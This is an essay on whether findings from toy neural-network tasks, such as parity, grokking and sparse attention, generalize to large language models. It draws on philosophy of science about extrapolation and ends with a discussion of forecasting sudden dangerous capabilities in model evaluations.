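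This is good evidence for the remedy but weaker evidence for the diagnosis. Wen and colleagues looked inside a small network trained only to copy, but they could observe only the answers of the commercial models. Their explanation predicts the effect of repetition, but that effect was also one of the observations that led them to the explanation. They present the mixture of two methods as a conjecture and say there is still no full theory of why deeper transformers fail. Researchers could test the diagnosis more directly on an open model with several billion parameters by finding its induction heads, switching them off while it copies a repetitive string, and checking whether it stops jumping to the wrong repetition.

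## What would justify generalizing from a toy task

Wen and colleagues could not check whether the commercial models copy strings the same way as their small network. We can't tell whether a small model works the same way as a large one unless we know how the large one works, and then we hardly need the small one. The same problem arises when researchers study animals to learn about people, or run a pilot study to plan a national policy. Philosophers of science have proposed several ways around it.

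### The extrapolator's circle

Daniel Steel calls this difficulty the extrapolator's circle in *Across the Boundaries* (2008). His main example is aflatoxin, a poison from mould that causes liver cancer in rats but apparently not in mice. People exposed to it also develop liver cancer more often, but many of them carry hepatitis B, which also causes liver cancer. Researchers may not feed people aflatoxin to test its effect, so they needed to know whether people respond to it more like rats or like mice.

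In *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, a review of Steel's book, Trott points out a problem with assuming that a result carries over unless we know a reason it should not. The less we know, the fewer differences we are aware of, so extrapolation becomes easiest to justify where we know least.

Steel's answer is comparative process tracing. Researchers first work out the chain of steps from cause to effect in the animal. They then compare animals and people only at the stages where a difference is likely and would matter, preferably at a late stage through which any effect must pass. If the two match at that late stage, earlier differences can't have blocked the effect. Rats, mice and people metabolize aflatoxin similarly in the first phase. In the second phase, mice detoxify it very effectively, but rats and people do not. The rat is therefore the better model for people, and researchers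 could establish this without following the whole process in people.

In a transformer, information from earlier tokens can reach the position where the model makes its prediction only through attention. Any skill that depends on context must therefore use attention, so researchers can compare how a small network and a language model use it without understanding everything else in either. Similar attention is not enough to justify generalizing from the small network to the language model, because the layers of neurons still have to turn the information into an answer.

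Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, objects that Steel's method works for explaining effects that have already occurred but often fails for predicting new ones. People had already eaten aflatoxin and developed cancer, so there was a process to trace. Suppose instead that free mosquito nets reduced malaria in one region, and a government wants to know whether they would in another. The nets work only if people hang them over their beds, and some may use them for fishing. Nobody can observe what people in the second region do with the nets until someone hands them out, and handing them out would already be the experiment. Khosrowi suggests testing parts of the process separately, for example by checking whether the insecticide on the nets kills local mosquitoes and asking people how they would use a net.

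The circle is less of an obstacle with open language models than in medicine, because researchers can experiment on the model itself. Toy tasks are still useful for suggesting what to look for. Few people would have searched a language model for cosines if researchers had not found small networks using them to add.

### Conditions that a cause needs

The philosopher Nancy Cartwright stresses that a cause rarely produces its effect alone. It needs supporting conditions, so even a perfect experiment shows only that the cause worked where those conditions were present. Khosrowi gives the example of smaller classes, which may help pupils more when teachers are good. In the simplest case,

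$$\text{effect of smaller classes}=\beta+\gamma W,$$

where $W$ is the quality of the teachers, $\beta$ is the effect that does not depend on it, and $\gamma$ is how much better teaching adds. If $\beta=1$ and $\gamma=4$, the effect is 4.6 points where $W=0.9$ and 3 points where $W=0.5$. To carry the result over, a researcher would measure $W$ in the new place and adjust.

But $\gamma$ may also differ between places. Extra tuition might help pupils follow their lessons in one country but lower their results in another, where classmates look down on those who receive it. Adjusting for the amount of tuition would then make the prediction worse. Researchers may have to run the experiment in the new place to learn $\gamma$ there, which is the same circle as before.

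Checking whether a toy task's conditions hold in language model training can still explain why a result fails to carry over. For example, grokking needs repeated examples, which most web text lacks. Some language models did grok after Huang and colleagues gave them frequent examples of modular addition.

### Agreement between different models

Every simple model contains false assumptions, so a result might be due to one of them. Michael Weisberg's account of robustness analysis addresses this worry. Researchers build several models with different simplifications, look for a result they all share, and identify the common structure that produces it. A standard example from ecology is that, in many models of predators and prey, a poison that kills both raises the proportion of prey, because it also reduces the predators' food supply. This result does not depend on the exact equations for how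 the animals breed.

Critics reply that agreement between models is not evidence about the world if all the models share a false assumption. For instance, nearly all the parity experiments use random bits and a rule that never changes. Ten variations that keep both features would show that a result does not depend on string length or network width, but not that it would hold for text. The most informative variations therefore change whatever most distinguishes the toy task from language.

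### Possible and actual explanations

Reutlinger, Hangleiter and Hartmann (2016) argue in *Understanding (With) Toy Models* that what scientists gain from an extremely simple, highly idealized model depends on whether it belongs to a well-confirmed theory. A model of one planet circling the sun leaves out the other planets, but we can use Newton's theory to work out what effect they would have and when we can ignore them. Such a model can explain how the planet actually moves. A model that doesn't belong to such a theory often explains only how something could happen. Thomas Schelling's model of housing, for example, shows that neighbourhoods could become segregated even if nobody wants to live in a segregated one, but it doesn't establish that this is why real cities are segregated.

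By this standard, multitask sparse parity explains how a smooth loss curve could arise from many sudden steps. We need separate evidence that language models learn in such steps before we can say that their smooth loss curves arise this way.

Some philosophers think this view underrates simple models. They argue that a model can accurately describe one real tendency of its target, as long as we don't mistake its simplifications for claims about the target. But we still have to decide which features of the model to take literally. For toy tasks, that is the point in dispute, because sudden learning might be a tendency of all networks or a consequence of using parity as the task.

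### The case for simple settings

If we had a well-confirmed theory of deep learning, it could justify generalizing from a toy task, as Newton's theory justifies generalizing from a single planet. Simon and colleagues argue that such a theory is emerging and that solvable settings are part of the evidence for it.

One of their examples shows how a very simple case can yield a number that holds in more realistic networks. Take a loss with a single weight $x$ and curvature $\lambda$, so that $L=\tfrac12\lambda x^2$. One step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ gives

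$$x\;\to\;x-\eta\lambda x=(1-\eta\lambda)\,x.$$

The weight $x$ converges to the minimum if the curvature $\lambda$ is below $2/\eta$, and overshoots further at every step if $\lambda$ is above it. With a learning rate $\eta$ of 0.01, the limit is 200. Each step multiplies $x$ by $-0.5$ at a curvature of 150, and by $-1.5$ at 250.

Researchers trained three types of network to classify images, using the whole training set at every step. At each learning rate $\eta$ they tried, the greatest curvature of the loss rose to about $2/\eta$ and stayed there. The one-weight model gives the same value, but its weight would grow without limit above that value, while the real networks kept learning. Explaining why they remain stable required a further theory of how the loss differs from a parabola. Language models usually train on small batches with other optimizers, so the same value may not apply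 to them.

In another example, developers can scale a network's weights and learning rates so that the best learning rate for a narrow model is nearly the best for a wide one. They can then tune the narrow model, which is cheaper to train, and use the same setting for the wide one. Both models train on the same kind of data, so the method's success supports extrapolating across sizes more than across tasks. According to Simon and colleagues, the theory behind the method concerns infinitely wide networks and does not fully explain why it works so well at practical widths.

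They also want a theory to be "humble", meaning that its users should know where it breaks down. They expect a theory of realistic deep learning to fail in many small, handcrafted cases. This is awkward for anyone who relies on toy tasks, because if they are right, small networks do some things that large ones don't, and a researcher who starts from a small network may end up explaining one of those.

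There is also no theory yet into which most toy tasks would fit. Deep linear networks and linearized networks can be solved because each leaves out one kind of nonlinearity. Simon and colleagues mention many solvable models that keep both kinds, including some of modular arithmetic and attention, but each captures only part of nonlinear learning, and no framework connects them. They argue that a theory of one component can be useful long before anyone has a theory of the whole, and they give the transfer of learning rates as an example. This is their reply to the objection that all these models are primitive compared with a language model.

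### The case that toy results mislead

Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, make a strong case against much of this research. They examine three celebrated findings, including grokking. Outside small algorithmic datasets, grokking has typically required initial weights much larger than usual, and it looks dramatic partly because it is plotted as accuracy rather than loss.

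Their other two cases follow a similar pattern. In double descent, a network's error on new data falls, rises, and falls again as the network grows. Ordinary precautions against overfitting remove the effect, and it generally does not appear in studies of how language models improve with size. According to the lottery ticket hypothesis, a large network contains a much smaller one that could have learned the task by itself. This seems to be true, but the usual way to find the small network is to train the large one first, so the finding has not reduced the computation needed for training.

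They also show how easy it is to "explain" such findings afterwards. They rounded the weights of some networks and counted how many were prime. The count tracked performance on new data in one example of grokking and one of double descent. The correlation was real, but nobody would expect controlling the number of prime weights to improve a network. An explanation therefore has to predict something beyond the case that prompted it.

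Their evidence does not show that toy results usually mislead, because they deliberately chose phenomena that are rare in practice. Including induction heads, or the waves that language models use in addition, would make toy results look better. They also judge findings by usefulness, not by whether the findings hold in a language model, and an explanation can be true of large models without helping anyone to build them.

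Jeffares and van der Schaar want researchers to keep studying these phenomena. Work on grokking, for instance, drew attention to a numerical instability in the function that turns a network's scores into probabilities, and led to a more stable alternative. They recommend using odd cases to test general theories, publishing negative results, and recording predictions before running an experiment (preregistration).

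### Five tests

Together, these arguments suggest five tests for a claim that a finding from a toy task holds in language models.

1. The conditions that the effect needs in the toy task are also present in the language model.
2. The same internal mechanism produces the effect in both.
3. The same intervention changes the effect in the same way in both.
4. The toy results give a numerical prediction for the language model, made before anyone takes the measurement.
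5. The result survives changes to the toy task, especially changes that make it more like language.

The kind of finding determines which of the five matter. A claim about why a skill arrives late is causal, so it needs at least a shared mechanism or a shared response to intervention. A successful numerical prediction is strong support if other plausible theories would have predicted a different number. Comparing conditions usually takes the least work and can stop a bad extrapolation early, but passing this test proves little, because the comparison may omit a condition that nobody thought of.

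### Testing the claim about sparse attention

Baherwani and colleagues claim that language models acquire some skills late because they are slow to learn which few tokens to attend to. Their evidence comes from both toy tasks and Pythia, so the claim is a good one to apply the tests to.

The task of sixteen simultaneous parities meets three conditions: only a few of many positions matter, finding only some of them doesn't improve predictions, and the calculation is easy once the network has found them all. Copying a word from earlier in a passage meets the first and third. It may not meet the second, since a model may predict a little better once it attends to roughly the right part of the text. Other skills, such as addition, don't meet the third. Kantamneni and Tegmark traced GPT-J's addition errors to late layers of neurons, after attention had brought the two numbers together. Even if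 findings from the parity task generalize to copying, they may not explain why a model is slow to learn arithmetic.

Whether two mechanisms count as the same depends on what we compare. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, lists five possibilities: what a component does, when it develops, where in the network it is, how it interacts with other components, and which region of weight space it corresponds to. An accompanying study found that attention to the previous token developed in a strikingly consistent way across language models, but its location was much less consistent.

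By these criteria, the parity network and Pythia match only in part. Heads in both come to concentrate on the relevant tokens, but an induction head depends on a head in an earlier layer, and the parity network has only one layer. In one of the Pythia examples, a head also corrected a pattern it already had instead of starting its search from nothing. When the model had to work out which of two people received something, the head first attended strongly to the wrong name, John, and later to the right one, Mary.

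The way Baherwani and colleagues selected heads is another reason for caution. Many of the heads that most influenced the answer were becoming attention sinks, which attend to the first token whatever the text. The researchers excluded these heads to study patterns they could interpret. The remaining heads were enough to recover most of the improvement, but the excluded ones suggest that learning to ignore irrelevant tokens may also matter.

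**Intervention.** Supplying the right attention patterns helped in both settings, but the toy task was the only one where Baherwani and colleagues supplied them during training. The closest equivalent in language models is Olsson and colleagues' change to the architecture, which made induction easier.

A closer match is possible for copying, because software can compute the right attention pattern for any text. For each token, it would find the previous occurrence of the same token and raise the attention score of the token that followed. If a language model trained with this bias learned to copy almost at once, the claim would pass the test for that skill.

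Baherwani and colleagues also tried pre-pretraining. They trained models with 160 million parameters on brackets or patterns of coloured cells, then on 10 billion tokens of web text. The ability to complete a repeated word tended to emerge earlier than in models trained only on text, even after counting the artificial tokens, but the ability to continue a numbered list did not consistently emerge earlier. They warn that their four seeds are too few for firm conclusions. Pre-pretraining also changes every part of the network, so even a clear benefit would not show that attention was responsible.

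**Advance prediction.** No one has yet tested the claim by predicting a result in advance. The toy experiments show that the delay grows as the context gets longer, but Baherwani and colleagues did not use them to calculate when a Pythia model would acquire a skill. They could predict a ratio, such as how many times longer a model takes to learn to copy a word across 1,000 tokens than across 100, and publish it before examining the checkpoints. They would need many prompts at each distance because the timing varies from prompt to prompt. Cagnetta and colleagues came closer to passing such a test by calculating the slope of a loss curve from the statistics of the text.

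**Changes to the toy task.** Baherwani and colleagues built a second task from cellular automata, which are rows of coloured cells that change by a fixed rule. A lookup table determines each new cell's colour from three neighbouring cells in the previous row. There were four colours and, in the main experiments, 256 tables, and the network had to infer from earlier rows which table applied. Partial knowledge helps in this task, unlike in parity. With a random table, someone who knows the table and two of the three cells can guess the new colour correctly about half the time, versus about a quarter by blind guessing.

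The delay also appeared in this task and grew with the length of the row. With 512 cells, the network made no progress in 10,000 steps. When the researchers biased its attention towards the three relevant cells, the plateau shrank to about 100 steps, whatever the length of the row. Changing the number of tables or colours mostly left the plateau unchanged, unless the task became too hard to learn. The central result therefore does not require partial answers to be worthless, as they are in parity.

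Conclusions about architecture were less robust, as the table shows.

| Change to the network | Sixteen parities | Cellular automata |
|---|---|---|
| More attention heads of the same size | Helps | Helps |
| More layers | No benefit, or much worse | Helps when there are many tables |
| 128 very small heads | Still learns quickly | Learns much more slowly |
| MLP-Mixer, which learns fixed mixing weights in place of attention | Much better than a transformer | Worse than a transformer |

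A developer who had seen only the parity results might have chosen a shallow network with fixed mixing weights, which would be a poor design for language.

Varying the parity task also shows that patterns involving about half the bits are the hardest, so "sparse" does not quite describe what makes a pattern hard. With 32 input bits, the network could usually learn an output within 10,000 steps only if the output depended on one bit or on all 32. There are 32 ways to choose one bit out of 32, but about 601 million ways to choose 16. Copying a single token is thus among the easiest patterns in the toy task, at least when the context is short. If language models are slow to learn to copy a token, the reason may be the length of the text or the need to find the token by its content, and neither toy task includes a search by content.

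There is good evidence that missing attention patterns held back a few simple skills in Pythia models of up to 410 million parameters. The evidence is weaker that these patterns take long to learn for the same reason as in the toy tasks. Baherwani and colleagues leave open whether their findings hold for larger models and more sophisticated abilities.

### What public checkpoints leave out

Researchers need checkpoints, or the means to train the model themselves, to test a mechanism or an intervention during training. Public checkpoints exist for models with tens of billions of parameters, such as OLMo 3 32B, which is about 78 times the size of the largest Pythia model in the attention study. Researchers could repeat that study on OLMo 3 32B, but with a single pretraining run they could not see how much the timing depends on the random seed.

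The developers of the most capable models publish no checkpoints. Outsiders can compare the answers of successive releases, but these may differ in size, data, architecture and post-training. A sudden improvement between releases therefore doesn't show that a model improved suddenly during training. Anyone drawing conclusions about these models has to extrapolate once more, from open language models to closed ones. Developers could run the tests on their own checkpoints and let outside researchers check the results.

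### Forecasting sudden dangerous capabilities

Suppose a developer tests each checkpoint of a new model on breaking into a well-defended computer network, and every checkpoint fails. Toy tasks give the developer a reason not to be reassured, since a neural network can make steady progress towards a solution while its score stays flat. But this only shows that a sudden jump in the score is possible. To say that a jump is likely, or when it will come, the developer would need to extrapolate to an effect that nobody has yet observed in the model. Khosrowi considers this kind of extrapolation the hardest to justify.

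The existing tools do not solve this problem. Nanda and colleagues could measure progress on modular addition because they had already reverse-engineered the trained network. Inserting attention patterns requires a later checkpoint that already has the ability. Training with many random seeds would show how much the timing varies, but a developer is unlikely to train its largest model more than once.

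A trend from earlier models may also stop holding when developers change how they train models. Trott recounts one of Steel's examples, a Malaysian village where irrigation allowed two rice crops a year. Everyone gained at first, but then landowners found that harvesting machines suited the new schedule better than hired labour, and poorer villagers lost wages. The project had changed the relations that any forecast of its effects would have relied on. Similarly, a new architecture or a new phase of training could lead models to acquire a skill much earlier than expected from the trend.

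Developers can still follow the advice to test parts of a process separately. Breaking into a network, for example, involves finding a weakness, writing code to exploit it, and moving from one machine to another. A model may improve steadily at each step without ever completing the whole attack. Testing the steps can give earlier warning than a pass-or-fail score for the whole attack, but it won't always, because Liu and colleagues found that models sometimes master a composite task before its components.

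A developer could also apply the logic of the attention experiment without looking inside the model. Evaluators would supply the result of one step, such as the location of the weakness, and see whether the model can do the rest. If it can, finding the weakness is the step holding it back, and evaluators can watch that step more closely at later checkpoints. This could show how much of the task a model can already do while its overall score is still zero, though it would not predict when the jump will happen.
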